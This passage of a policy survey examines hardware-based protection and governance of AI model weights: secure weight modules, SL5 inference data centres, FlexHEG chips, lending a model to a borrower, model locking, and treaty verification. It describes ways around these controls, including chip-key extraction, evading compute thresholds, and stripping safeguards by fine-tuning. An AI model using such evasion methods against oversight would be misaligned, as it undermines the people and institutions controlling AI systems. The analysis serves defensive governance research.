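Today's HSMs contain fairly simple cryptographic chips, but the SWM would enclose what Gekker and colleagues call "effectively a full GPU". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* explains that existing experience carries over poorly because much of the research on tamper resistance concerns smart cards and other small, low-power chips, while AI chips draw hundreds of watts and combine several pieces of silicon in one package. The enclosure has to let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in. The FlexHEG proposals,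 which put a similar enclosure around AI chips to enforce rules, face the same difficulty.

The size of frontier models makes this worse. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them just to hold its weights, before counting the memory needed for users' prompts. The "module" would have to be either one large sealed cabinet or a group of sealed boxes with protected links between them. Opening either to replace a failed part would set off the alarm.

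Gekker and colleagues suggest a target of less than 10 percent lost performance. They expect the accelerator's design, rather than the security features, to be the main bottleneck. A custom chip one generation behind Nvidia's latest would probably miss the target even if its security features did not slow it down.

Gekker and colleagues report estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to 4 years to develop. The estimates cover only this part of the module. They come from a 2023 book on encryption technologies, so the firms may not have had a hot, terabyte-scale device in mind. Gekker and colleagues also say that the existing FIPS standard was not written to explicitly cover state attackers. A new specification would have to cover active intrusion detection and side-channel attacks that use a chip's power consumption or electromagnetic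 emissions.

Models change faster than purpose-built hardware. The proposed accelerator is specialised for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, so a developer who adopted a different architecture might have to wait for new hardware. Updating the device's firmware is possible but awkward, because updates change the measurements that attestation relies on. Whoever verifies the device must accept the new measurements without leaving a period in which an attacker could use the old ones. A flaw in the circuits themselves may be impossible to patch.

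The experts at the workshop behind the agenda gave the module the ninth-highest importance score out of 68 proposals. Its cost-effectiveness score was 0.03, compared with 2.29 for the top proposal, a public collection of AI security guidance. The experts disagreed more about the module's importance than about that of confidential computing, with standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.52 on a five-point scale. They scored a one-line description of a high-end, tamper-proof enclave for weights, so the ranking shows support for the goal but is little evidence that this design would work.

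### Copying a model from its answers

Even a perfect module would not stop distillation, because users could still train another model on the answers it gives out. RAND acknowledged in 2024 that its device would not prevent abuse of legitimate access. Gekker and colleagues treat the problem as more central and say that solving it is a prerequisite for fully realising the module.

The analogy with HSMs fails here. Cryptographers design signatures so that even a vast number of them reveal nothing useful about the signing key, and they spent decades establishing that an HSM's operations are safe in this sense. A model's answers, however, are useful because they convey some of what the model has learned, and Gekker and colleagues say that no equivalent body of research exists for AI inference. RAND had said that it avoided SL5 measures requiring novel research, but this part of the device needs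 some.

The proposed remedies all limit what users receive. The module could return only the most likely next tokens, without the full list of probabilities, or withhold the model's written reasoning. It could also add calibrated noise, a method borrowed from differential privacy, which hides individual people's data in published statistics and can still leave averages useful. But noise strong enough to stop imitation may spoil the service, because the model's owner is trying to hide the same ability that customers are paying to use.

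Protecting the weights is still worthwhile even if others can imitate the model. Distillation takes many queries, which the owner can try to detect, and the result may be weaker than the original model, which a thief with the weights already has. The thief can also fine-tune the model unobserved, and Gekker and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning on relatively few examples can remove a model's safeguards while leaving its capabilities intact.

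### A data centre with one job

In August 2026, RAND published a design for SL5 that does not depend on the module being ready. The design is for a secure inference data centre, a building made to run finished models and protect them from the most capable states. Its three main elements are partitioning, one-way data links and formally verified protocols.

Partitioning divides the installation into separate realms, so that an attacker who breaks into one does not gain access to the rest. Data diodes, which are one-way links, restrict the traffic between realms. A typical diode is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other, so no software fault can make it carry data backwards. A realm that receives prompts through a diode cannot reply over the same link, so an intruder cannot have the two-way exchange that most remote break-ins depend on.

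A diode does not stop theft on its own. Answers have to leave the building, and an attacker who controlled what went into the outgoing link could use it to send out weights too. The protocols between realms therefore have to limit what each message may contain. RAND wants these protocols formally verified, which means proving that they behave as specified. A verified protocol could still leak weights, because the specification might not rule out every way of hiding stolen data inside permitted messages.

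RAND says that such data centres "can be implemented today using proven technologies". It was less optimistic about SL5 in 2024, but it was then considering models that had to be continuously available online. It wrote that off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The 2026 design has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND acknowledges that these constraints limit general use, and it recommends the data centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether inference could continue at all at SL5, and RAND's answer is that it can, but not for a mass-market chatbot.

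Comer, who works at RAND, and Young had made similar choices in March 2026 for a data centre facing state attackers. Their design has no networking and few people on site, and it assumes that users can tolerate delays and intermittent service. An analyst could submit a batch of documents and collect the results later, but a programmer could not work with an AI agent all day.

Data diodes are established products, so the word "proven" fits them better than it fits formal verification, which is still slow and expensive. Galois' *High Voltage*, a project that RAND's AI security centre conceived and funded, uses AI to try to verify about 1,200 lines of code from WireGuard, a program for encrypted connections, on a schedule that Galois says would be infeasible with traditional manual methods. That may be enough code for a small protocol between two realms, but it is a tiny part of the software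 in a data centre. The August report recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so RAND is claiming that the components exist, and nobody has yet shown that they work together.

Fixed software also conflicts with ordinary security practice. RAND's suggested measures for SL3 include installing critical updates on production systems within seven days, and this measure carries over to SL5. The case for leaving software alone is that an update channel can also carry malicious code, and that many flaws do no harm if no attacker can reach them. This argument is plausible for a small system behind verified links, but leaving software alone is riskier for the large body of code that runs a modern GPU, where a specially written prompt might still reach a flaw.

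### A locked building and a locked chip

A secure inference data centre protects weights at the boundary of the whole installation, while hardware binding protects them at the boundary of the chip or TEE. Guards, walls and controlled links can protect weights even on chips that have no chip key, but the owner of the weights must trust whoever runs the building.

The two approaches also fail differently. Chip binding can stop a thief from reading the weights even after a server is stolen from an ordinary data centre, while a secure data centre relies more on stopping the server from leaving. An attacker who learns how to extract keys from a common chip could defeat chip binding wherever that chip is in use, but would still have to get inside a secure data centre to try the attack there. An owner can use both approaches, and RAND's demand for eight independent layers of defence at SL5 is a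 reason to do so.

The main objection to building such a facility is its cost. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that the US government start with small pilot facilities for inference only. These could test equipment, run sensitive government work and, in an emergency, hold a model that turns out after training to need the highest protection. Full-scale, government-owned SL5 facilities would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Nevo argues that companies will not pay for these facilities because they bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft and would fall behind competitors who spent less on security. The aim is to have the option ready, though not necessarily to use it at once. The pilots would reveal practical problems before anyone commits the larger sum.

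### Weights fixed in silicon

The most extreme way to tie a model to hardware is to build the weights into the chip, as the chip company Taalas did in 2026. The physical pattern of the circuits represents the weights, so there is no file to load and no weight key. The chip can only ever run one model, and software cannot separate the weights from it.

This gives some protection against remote theft. An intruder who takes over the server can send prompts to the chip, but if the designers provide no way to read the weights out, the server's memory holds no weight file to copy.

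But weights built into circuits can still be stolen, because every chip sold contains them in readable form, without the encryption that would make them useless to a thief who lacks the key. A well-equipped laboratory can strip a chip layer by layer, photograph each layer and work out the weights from the pattern. That would be laborious for a large model, but it needs to succeed only once. The module's last defence, erasing its secrets when someone opens the case, is unavailable because nobody can quickly erase a pattern of metal and silicon.

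The chip's manufacturer also has to receive the weights as part of the design, so there are more copies to protect, at another company. A stolen chip works for anyone who plugs it in, unless the designers add a separate lock that ties the chip to its owner.

If the weights are fixed in silicon, a developer who finds a dangerous flaw in the model cannot correct them and has to filter the model's inputs and outputs or replace every chip. Others could still distil the model by training on its answers, which a faster chip would supply sooner. A maker could instead store encrypted weights permanently on the chip and keep the key in erasable memory, but the secrecy would then come from the encryption, as it does in any other form of hardware-bound weights.

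## Governance designs that make chips enforce rules on weights

A developer who encrypts weights to prevent theft also decides how people may use them, and can change that decision at any time. Governance designs use the same encryption to restrict people who have the model lawfully. Some let a customer run a borrowed model on their own server without being able to copy it. Others restrict the developer who trained the model, on chips the developer owns. Restricting the developer is much harder, because anyone who has had the unencrypted weights even briefly can keep a copy and ignore the rules.

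### A model on loan

In November 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, and a start-up that makes software for secure hardware demonstrated how one party could lend an AI model to another. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* describes a "custodian" with a powerful model and a "borrower" who wants to run it on the borrower's own machines. The custodian doesn't trust the borrower with the weights, and wants reliable figures on the borrower's usage and an off-switch that the borrower cannot remove.

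Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes the resulting system, AIGovTool. It ran on a third-generation Intel Xeon processor, inside an enclave built with SGX, Intel's TEE technology. The model was COVIDNet, a small neural network for detecting signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

The enclave starts up without a model. It sends an attestation to the custodian's server, and if the attestation passes, the custodian sends the model over an encrypted connection. Users can then submit queries, up to a limit the custodian sets. Before answering each query, the enclave checks with the server that the user has queries left. A user who runs out has to wait for the custodian to grant more.

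The custodian triggers the off-switch by shutting down its own server. The enclave can then no longer get approval, so it stops answering. Cutting the connection has the same effect, so the borrower gains nothing by doing it. The drawback is that an accidental outage at the custodian's end also stops the borrower's service.

AIGovTool measured use by counting queries, which works for a network like COVIDNet that does about the same work for every X-ray, but would work poorly for a language model, where one request might take a second and another an hour. The demonstration also placed no limit on what people used the model for. The Future of Life Institute says the system is not necessarily ready to deploy, because it ran on ordinary processors, which are slow for AI, and some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. Even so, the system enforced a lender's limit on someone else's computer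 using hardware already on sale. The institute suggests that a country like the United States could lease advanced models to its allies this way while keeping the allies' data confidential.

The custodian could set the terms because it had the weights first. The borrower could run other programs on the server, but they would not have received the model. A rule that binds the model's own developer can't rely on withholding the weights, since the developer has them from the start.

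### Licensing the chips

Two papers from January 2024 examined ways to build controls into the chips themselves. Aarne, Fist and Withers wrote *Secure, Governable Chips* for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Kulp and colleagues wrote *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND working paper. Later authors took two mechanisms from these papers, licences for chips and limits on how many chips can work together, but neither ties a model's weights to a chip.

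An operating licence, which Kulp and colleagues call offline licensing, is a signed message that lets a chip run for a limited time. An authority can stop the chip by declining to renew the licence. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, this is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a command to stop. AIGovTool's off-switch worked for the same reason.

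The other mechanism, from the RAND working paper, is the "fixed set", in which chips exchange data at full speed only within an agreed group and very slowly with anything outside it. This prevents anyone from combining many small groups into one large training cluster. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) notes that such a limit would also block ordinary backups of large models, and suggests exempting data that the chips have encrypted so that only the same group can decrypt it. The exemption would bind weights to hardware in a modest way, although its purpose is to stop groups from pooling their computing power.

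A licence applies only to the chip. Weights trained on a licensed chip will run just as well on an unlicensed one, so an authority that licenses training cannot control the weights once they are trained. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a survey that grew out of a workshop in August 2024, also concentrates on chips. It covers offline licensing and ways to verify training, inference, cluster configuration and location. It mentions protecting the weights as a further benefit of encrypting the links between chips.

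### The parts of FlexHEG

FlexHEG adds control over the weights. The concept came from David "davidad" Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which later commissioned a three-part report on it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short memo from August 2024, lists seven kinds of rule that the chips might enforce. One would require developers to encrypt weights so that only other FlexHEG devices, or only specified ones, can use them. Under the memo's conditions for the hardware, nobody should be able to bypass the rules without permanently disabling the chip, and those in charge should be able to change the rules without replacing the hardware.

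*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes pairing each AI chip with a "guarantee processor" that would check the chip's work against the rules and could block or encrypt data leaving it. The processor's design would be public, so that people who distrust the manufacturer could inspect it and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so that it could spot-check the AI chip's results.

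A secure enclosure surrounds both chips and their memory. If the aim is only to verify what a chip has done, the enclosure can be tamper-evident, meaning an inspector can later see that someone opened it. To enforce a rule about future use, the enclosure has to destroy the chip as well as erase its secrets when someone breaks in, for example with charged capacitors that burn out the chip's circuits. Erasing the secrets is enough for the secure weight module, but a FlexHEG owner may be happy to lose the secrets if that leaves an unrestricted chip.

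Chips fail, which makes sealing them awkward. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's account of training Llama 3 on 16,000 Nvidia H100s. Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days and traced 78 percent of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware issues. If each chip has its own enclosure, staff can swap a failed unit as they do now. A sealed rack would need spare chips inside.

The guarantee processor also has to monitor what the AI chip is doing, and an untrusted chip might misreport it. In the design that Petrie and Aarne favour, data can enter or leave the enclosure only through an "interlock", a component that the guarantee processor controls. The network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre, is a promising place for the interlock because another company can make a replacement controller. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary.

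Encrypting everything that passes through the interlock takes computing power, and the amount depends on where the interlock sits. Petrie and Aarne estimate it for an H100 by multiplying the bandwidth of each connection by about 75 operations per byte. Encrypting the 128 gigabytes a second that can flow towards the wider network would take about 0.5 percent of the chip's capacity. Encrypting the 900 gigabytes a second between neighbouring GPUs would take about 3 percent, and encrypting traffic between the chip and its own memory would take about 11 percent. Putting the interlock on the network card would take the least computing power, but the fast links between neighbouring GPUs don't pass through that card. Those GPUs would have to share one enclosure or encrypt their links in some other way.

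### From training to use

Suppose a rule covers every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a developer starts a training run on thousands of FlexHEG chips.

Petrie and Aarne describe a procedure they call encrypted cluster formation. The developer first declares which chips will send data to which others. Each guarantee processor lists its recipients and finds their public keys, either in a local table or by asking an outside authority to approve the connections. It then generates a random session key, encrypts that key for each recipient and sends it. After this, chips outside the declared group cannot read the data sent within it. To save work, each sender uses a single session key for all its recipients, so an attacker who breaks into one chip can read everything its senders transmit and forge their messages.

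While the model trains, the guarantee processors count operations. Each keeps a log with one entry for every chip that has contributed to its data, and sends the log with any data it transmits. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. A simple running total at A would count A's 2,000 operations twice and reach 5,000, but the log's separate entries give the correct total of 3,000. The log stays small, at about 30 megabytes for a million contributing chips.

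A developer might try to hide earlier training by feeding its results in as ordinary data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor can record a fingerprint of the incoming data and require an auditor to confirm that a human produced it. It can instead accept only data whose fingerprint somebody registered long before. Petrie and Aarne calculate that if this waiting period were three months and a rule capped each run at 10^26 operations, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 by restarting.

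Then the developer tries to export the finished model. Because the log records more than 10^26 operations, the guarantee processor will release the weights only in encrypted form. Petrie and colleagues describe two options for decryption. The first would let any FlexHEG chip decrypt the weights, so anyone with such a chip could run the model freely but could not modify it without approval or remove its safeguards. In the second, which they expect to be more common, the company would name particular chips belonging to its partners or customers. The first option carries a greater risk of theft, because an attacker could extract the weights by breaking any one FlexHEG chip.

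A customer then loads the encrypted file. The guarantee processor on the customer's chip checks for a signed record showing that the model passed any required evaluations. If the record is valid, the processor decrypts the weights inside the enclosure and runs the model with any required safeguards. The customer receives only the model's outputs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls this arrangement controlled deployment, and suggests that states could use it to assure each other that a civilian model stays in civilian data centres.

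The developer pays for the chips and the training but never sees the unencrypted weights. A developer who uses confidential computing only to prevent theft does not face this restriction. Researchers who study a model's internals would have to run their tools inside the enclosures and accept limits on what data they can take out.

The rule also has gaps. A developer could export an unencrypted model that falls just below the threshold, then fine-tune it or merge it with others on unrestricted chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* estimates that this is unlikely to improve the model more than a tenfold increase in training compute would, and recommends accounting for that gain when setting thresholds. Lowering the threshold tenfold would lock up many models that pose no danger themselves. A developer could also split one system into several networks and train each below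 the threshold, though smaller networks would probably perform worse.

Chips cannot enforce some rules, such as those that depend on a user's intent. If someone uses a model to search for weaknesses in a computer system, the hardware cannot detect whether that person intends to repair or exploit them.

### Model locking and the pause button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system for halting training runs above a set amount of computation. Its technical mechanisms include model locking, caps on operations, offline licences and fixed sets, most of which come from Scher and Thiergart's survey. With model locking, the chips encrypt the weights as training produces them, and nobody can use the finished model without a key from an oversight body.

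A lock is an odd part of a pause because it doesn't stop training. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to prevent dangerous models from being created, but a locked model already exists, and somebody could later steal the key or pressure the body that holds it. Locking makes more sense as a backup, because developers have much less reason to evade the cap on operations if the resulting file is useless to everyone.

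FlexHEG and model locking both encrypt the weights before the developer can copy them. The main difference is that chips apply one general rule to every model under a FlexHEG export rule, while officials decide on each model under model locking. The FlexHEG rule lets the developer choose its customers without any official handling the weight key. Officials can consider things a chip cannot measure, which matters because *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* accepts that many safety properties are still too vague to check automatically. But officials could also be slow, favour certain companies or give in to threats.

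FlexHEG chips could require an authority's signature for a particular action, and requiring one to decrypt a new model would amount to model locking. The two approaches also have much the same hardware requirements. The lock would not work if a chip's owner could read its memory during training. Al Ramiah and colleagues say that some of their mechanisms are not ready for deployment, particularly those that involve modifying hardware.

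### Abuse by whoever sets the rules

If chips enforce rules that can be updated remotely, whoever writes the updates has power over every chip owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says that a global regime of this kind "would have significant potential for abuse". Locked weights add to the danger, because people who have only an encrypted copy of a model could suddenly lose access to it if a new rule stopped their chips from decrypting it.

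The usual reply is to divide the power by having the guarantee processor accept an update only if a quorum has signed it, say five parties out of seven, so that no single government could impose a rule. This protects better against new restrictions than against a shutdown. Petrie and Aarne consider making owners install updates by having chips stop unless they receive a fresh licence every few months. If those licences also need five signatures out of seven, any three parties can halt every chip by refusing to sign.

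To reduce that threat, chips could also always be allowed to fall back on a minimal "baseline ruleset", which might restrict only the size of clusters. Authorities could also sign particular models as safe, so that chips would run them even if the other rules changed. But nobody could reliably force owners to install a correction to the baseline, so a loophole in it might never be closed. A signed model that looked safe at its release might also turn out to be dangerous.

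In Dalrymple's original idea, the rules would also limit what future rules could contain, such as by forbidding any that made chips report to the authorities. The 2025 report says this is probably infeasible for early versions, because engineers would have to define a term like "backdoor" in a formal language and get the permanent firmware right the first time. The people in charge also might not choose to restrict themselves this way. The expected privacy benefits have shrunk too. The memo of August 2024 said that checks on the chip would remove the need for chip registries and human inspections. Eight months later, the report predicted that early versions would need occasional inspections, and therefore a registry of owners and locations.

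In a more modest configuration, the "binding commitment", the chips' owner chooses the rule instead of an outside party. The owner cannot revoke it for a fixed period and can use the chips to prove this to others. For example, a developer could promise that for one year its chips will release large models only in encrypted form, and rivals could promise the same in return. The commitment lasts only as long as everyone keeps renewing it, but this configuration seems to give the least power to anyone other than the owner.

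The report's last defence is that a comprehensive regime will come about only if major states decide that AI is as dangerous as nuclear technology, and that such states would impose some form of oversight anyway. FlexHEG would at least make that oversight more private and transparent. This argument is persuasive if states reach that conclusion before the chips are in place. Once the chips are in place, a government could use them for much less serious reasons, since the report notes that rule-setters could exert great power with very few resources.

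### Why developers might refuse

FlexHEG would make work harder for the companies that have to adopt it. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that the extra cost would become a significant burden at 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulation requires the hardware, and 20 percent if there is high-level support. Other problems may be bigger than the extra cost. Large cloud companies would have to replace some of the systems they built to connect and encrypt their clusters. An automatic check could also mistake a permitted training run for a forbidden one, and the developer might then have to reveal secret methods to get it running again.

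Advocates reply that companies already want much of this hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes an adoption path that begins with developers who want to protect weights from theft and with US export rules. The export rules now support that path less than they did, because the report relied on the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which the US government announced in May 2025 it would rescind. The framework would have required certain data centres abroad to guard the weights of controlled models.

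*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also describes some commercial incentives for these mechanisms. If governments could monitor how buyers use chips, they might allow sales to more countries. A company like Nvidia could also detect customers who link large numbers of gaming chips to train AI, which breaks its terms. These benefits go mainly to chip makers, while model developers bear most of the restrictions.

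Demand for security may not lead developers to adopt FlexHEG either. A developer who fears theft can buy confidential computing and keep control of the keys and the rules. Giving up access to its own weights as well does little for the developer unless competitors do the same, so that step would probably require a law or an agreement between states.

### Hardware that is not ready

FlexHEG could also arrive too late. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a chip maker would need one to four years to build it into new designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If a manufacturer had started when they wrote, in April 2025, this process would end in late 2028 at the earliest, but their goal was large-scale deployment by 2027. Adding parts to existing servers could take two to four years if the work went smoothly.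 They estimate that a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million, which is small compared with the cost of the data centres.

Some of what these designs still lack is software. Nobody has yet shown how to follow a frontier training run across many thousands of chips and automatically decide whether it obeys a complicated rule. Limits on the number of operations are among the easier rules to check. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a language for describing such workloads and a system to check the descriptions would alone take about 20 person-years.

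A developer willing to impose rules on how customers use its weights can start with existing hardware, most easily with smaller models, without waiting for FlexHEG. Ordinary enclaves cannot force a chip's owner to run approved software, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to limit training. It matters less for a finished model because, as with AIGovTool, an owner who runs other software never receives the weights.

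In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) applies this thinking to models that anyone can download. Gomes argues that if governments restrict open weights without offering a supervised alternative, users will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unmonitored local copies. Many countries cannot train frontier models and depend on open ones. Gomes would therefore let weights circulate widely and put safeguards in the hardware that runs them, using existing enclaves and confidential computing as well as FlexHEG.

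The proposed chips would block unapproved fine-tuning, which can easily remove an open model's safeguards. In research that Gomes cites, ten malicious examples costing less than 20 cents were enough to do so. The attack also worked on a closed model through its developer's paid fine-tuning service, so keeping weights secret does not by itself prevent it.

Chips cannot enforce rules on weights that are already public. According to Gomes, the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million models by 2025, and people can run compressed versions of many of them on home computers. Chips could enforce rules only on models that developers encrypt before release. Users could run such a model on their own machines but could not adapt it freely, and that freedom is part of what Gomes means by "open-weight".

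## Locked weights as a tool for verifying treaties

If two governments agreed that their most capable AI models may run only under supervision, each would want to know every place where the other's models can run. Locking the weights to specific hardware might make this possible, because a model locked to a list of chips can run only where those chips are.

Under a treaty, the developer may be cheating with its own government's help, whereas the security literature treats the developer as the victim of a thief who has to break in. A cheating developer would have the chips in its own buildings, could take one to a laboratory at any time, and may have had the weights before they were encrypted. Scher and Thiergart therefore assume that the cheat is a well-funded, expert state, and their example is a treaty between the United States and China. They wrote their survey at the Machine Intelligence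 Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that believes building powerful AI under current conditions would probably kill everyone.

### Recording and locking

An early design for verifying treaties recorded weights without locking them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed it so that governments could check compliance with rules on large training runs. Firmware on each AI chip would occasionally log a hash of the weights in its memory. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change but cannot be used to reconstruct them. The developer would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors could later read the log and ask the developer to show which run had produced the weights behind each hash.

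Such a log is evidence of what a chip has done, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying the weights. Shavit's proposal doesn't cover copying because copies can spread undetected. Shavit also doesn't trust attestation from a chip whose owner can tamper with it, so inspectors would have to examine the chips in person.

Locking weights requires more secure hardware than keeping a log does. Suppose a chip's owner cuts open its enclosure and inspectors find the damage a month later. If the chip was keeping a log, the inspectors have caught a violation, and the treaty has worked more or less as intended. But if the chip stored a key to the weights, the owner may have had the weights for a month, and nobody can take them back. Petrie and Aarne make the same distinction in their FlexHEG design, between enclosures that only show tampering and enclosures that respond to it.

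### Counting chips instead of copies

In a survey published in November 2024 and posted as a preprint in June 2025, Scher and Thiergart discuss locking as one way to monitor inference. Such monitoring requires that the monitoring party know about every running copy of a model and that every known copy have the agreed oversight.

Locking is meant to meet the first requirement. Scher and Thiergart reason that if only chosen chips can decrypt and run a model, it becomes much easier to locate those chips and know where all of the model's inference is happening. Inspectors could then count chips, much as arms-control inspectors count missiles, without having to track copies of the encrypted file, which can't be counted and wouldn't run on other hardware.

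This works only if the list of chips is closed. If a key server instead releases the weight key to any chip that passes attestation, the other government also needs a trustworthy record of every release.

Scher and Thiergart's warning about extracted chip keys also applies to treaty verification. A stolen key would make the chip count misleading, because the model could run on unlisted hardware while inspectors found every listed chip in its place.

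The proposal takes up one short entry in an appendix and a sentence in the main text. The entry cites no earlier work, although six months before, OpenAI had called for encrypting weights to specific GPUs to prevent theft. Scher and Thiergart added the idea that if you know which chips can decrypt a model, you know where it runs.

### Two alternatives

The simplest alternative is to keep the weights in the data centre where the developer trained the model, or in a few such data centres, and monitor them closely. The security must withstand insiders working for the host country, so other countries would need to help run it. Scher and Thiergart consider the approach otherwise straightforward.

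The other alternative is to split the model. An internationally monitored site would perform a small but essential part of the computation, such as one layer, and the host country would do the rest wherever it liked, even in secret data centres. Every run would have to pass through the monitored site. But the host would see that layer's inputs and outputs on every run, and might use them to work out the layer or train a substitute for it.

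Monitoring would also be awkward because the site would receive intermediate numbers instead of readable prompts and answers. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the host send the text as well. The site could then re-run a small fraction of the requests in full to check that the text matched the numbers.

| Approach | Feasibility | Time to design and implement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stay in the training data centre | Medium | 1–5 years | Insiders who help the host country remove a copy |
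| Only chosen chips can decrypt the weights | Medium | 2–4 years | Physical extraction of a chip key |
| A monitored site takes part in every run | Medium | 1–5 years | A substitute for the missing part of the model |

"Medium" means that the approach needs some new technology that fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year. The estimates assume political will comparable to that behind the US response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. Scher and Thiergart describe the estimates as quick and have low confidence in most of them, so the ratings are little help in choosing among the three.

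The survey's written analysis is clearer. It concludes that the most promising way to monitor all use of a model is to keep its weights in a small number of monitored locations, provided that the security holds against insiders. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an informal version of the survey, was published in March and keeps only this approach. It describes monitoring every copy of a model as difficult but perhaps possible if a few data centres can protect the weights from theft, and it doesn't mention locking.

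### Verification without locked weights

Other treaty research mostly concerns what chips are doing rather than where weights can go. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten methods for detecting unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres. Some methods need little or no cooperation from the suspected country, while others need its permission.

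*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews to propose six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, including confidential computing. Two use separate devices: network taps that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The last three rely on people, through national intelligence agencies, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff.

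None of the six layers depends on locked weights. The chips' security features are meant to help establish which models, data and code the chips have used, for instance by logging traces of their activity for confidential analysis. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features and the separate devices until much more research is done. The layers that rely on people could be ready soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work.

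Baker and colleagues also limit their scope to uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. That includes frontier training and mass deployment, but not a secret copy of a one-terabyte model running on two or three servers. Locked weights, if they worked, could prevent such a copy from running.

### Sharing a model with a rival

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that FlexHEG chips could form "a kind of logical wall" that stops powerful models from moving to unapproved devices. This wall could be the basis for governing frontier AI internationally if there were also separate evidence that nobody was doing large training runs outside it.

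Aarne and Petrie also describe how locked weights could reassure a rival state. A state falling behind in AI may fear that its rival will soon be able to dominate it, and may act rashly while it still can. To reassure it, the leading state could send an encrypted copy of its best model to the other state's FlexHEG chips. The recipient could use the model in complete privacy, and the sender could not take it back, but the recipient could not extract the weights or remove the model's safeguards. Inspections alone could not make such an exchange safe for the sender. Aarne and Petrie doubt that chips could enforce a duty to share models without a trusted third party, and they expect that states would have to enforce it by other means.

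The proposal to verify treaties with FlexHEG does not rely on the chips alone. Breaking rules on training would require compromising many chips, and breaking rules on deployment only a few, but extracting a powerful model might take just one. The proposal therefore includes a chip registry and random on-site inspections, with tamper-resistant cameras as a supplement. Under the proposal, intelligence agencies would also look for secret projects.

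### Four premises

The argument that locking a model reveals everywhere it can run depends on four premises:

1. The weights that a state declares and locks are the ones it uses.
2. No unencrypted copy of those weights exists.
3. The chip keys stay secret.
4. The listed chips are where the state says they are.

Checking that a state uses the weights it declared looks like the most manageable verification task. A TEE can hash the weights together with the code that runs them, then sign the hash with the chip key. If the hash from a safety evaluation matches the hash from everyday use, the same model ran both times. A verifier can also repeat part of the training and compare hashes, which ties the model to a declared training run. Scher and Thiergart say this kind of verification is nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but existing hardware may not be secure enough for a treaty.

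In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) examines whether the TEEs now on sale could support a treaty. Gloria Z wrote the post during a MIRI fellowship, and it doesn't necessarily reflect the institute's views. Gloria Z warns that careless hashing rules could let two significantly different models share a hash without anyone breaking the hash function. This could happen if the rules don't fix the order of the weights, or if the chip computes the hash before the software has finished converting the weights into the form it will use.

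A matching hash also doesn't reveal models that a state hasn't declared. A government could lock a mediocre model and secretly run a better one on other chips, so a treaty would still need checks on training like those that Shavit and Baker et al. propose.

The premise that no unencrypted copy exists is probably the weakest. If the state under suspicion has the weights before they are encrypted, it can keep a copy, and no test can prove that it didn't. The weight key must also be kept from that state, which could otherwise wrap it for chips that are not on the list. Scher and Thiergart do not say who would encrypt the weights.

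One solution is for the chips to encrypt the weights during training, before the developer can copy them, as some FlexHEG rules would require. But this works only for models trained after the hardware is in place. For an existing model, the other party to the treaty would have to rely on people to report hidden copies. Scher and Thiergart suggest guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and interviewing AI staff in neutral locations. Such measures have exposed violations in other fields, but a few loyal engineers could hide a copy that fits on a single drive.

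Keeping the weights in one data centre depends on the same premise, but inspectors there could at least start monitoring before training began, leaving no unsupervised gap between training and encryption.

Chip keys are hard to keep secret from a party suspected of breaking a treaty when that party owns the chips. MIRI notes that current chip security isn't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a private key. Gloria Z says it is relatively easy for a party to a treaty to extract keys by tapping the connection between a processor and its memory. Such a party doesn't have to get past the cameras and locked cages of a commercial data centre.

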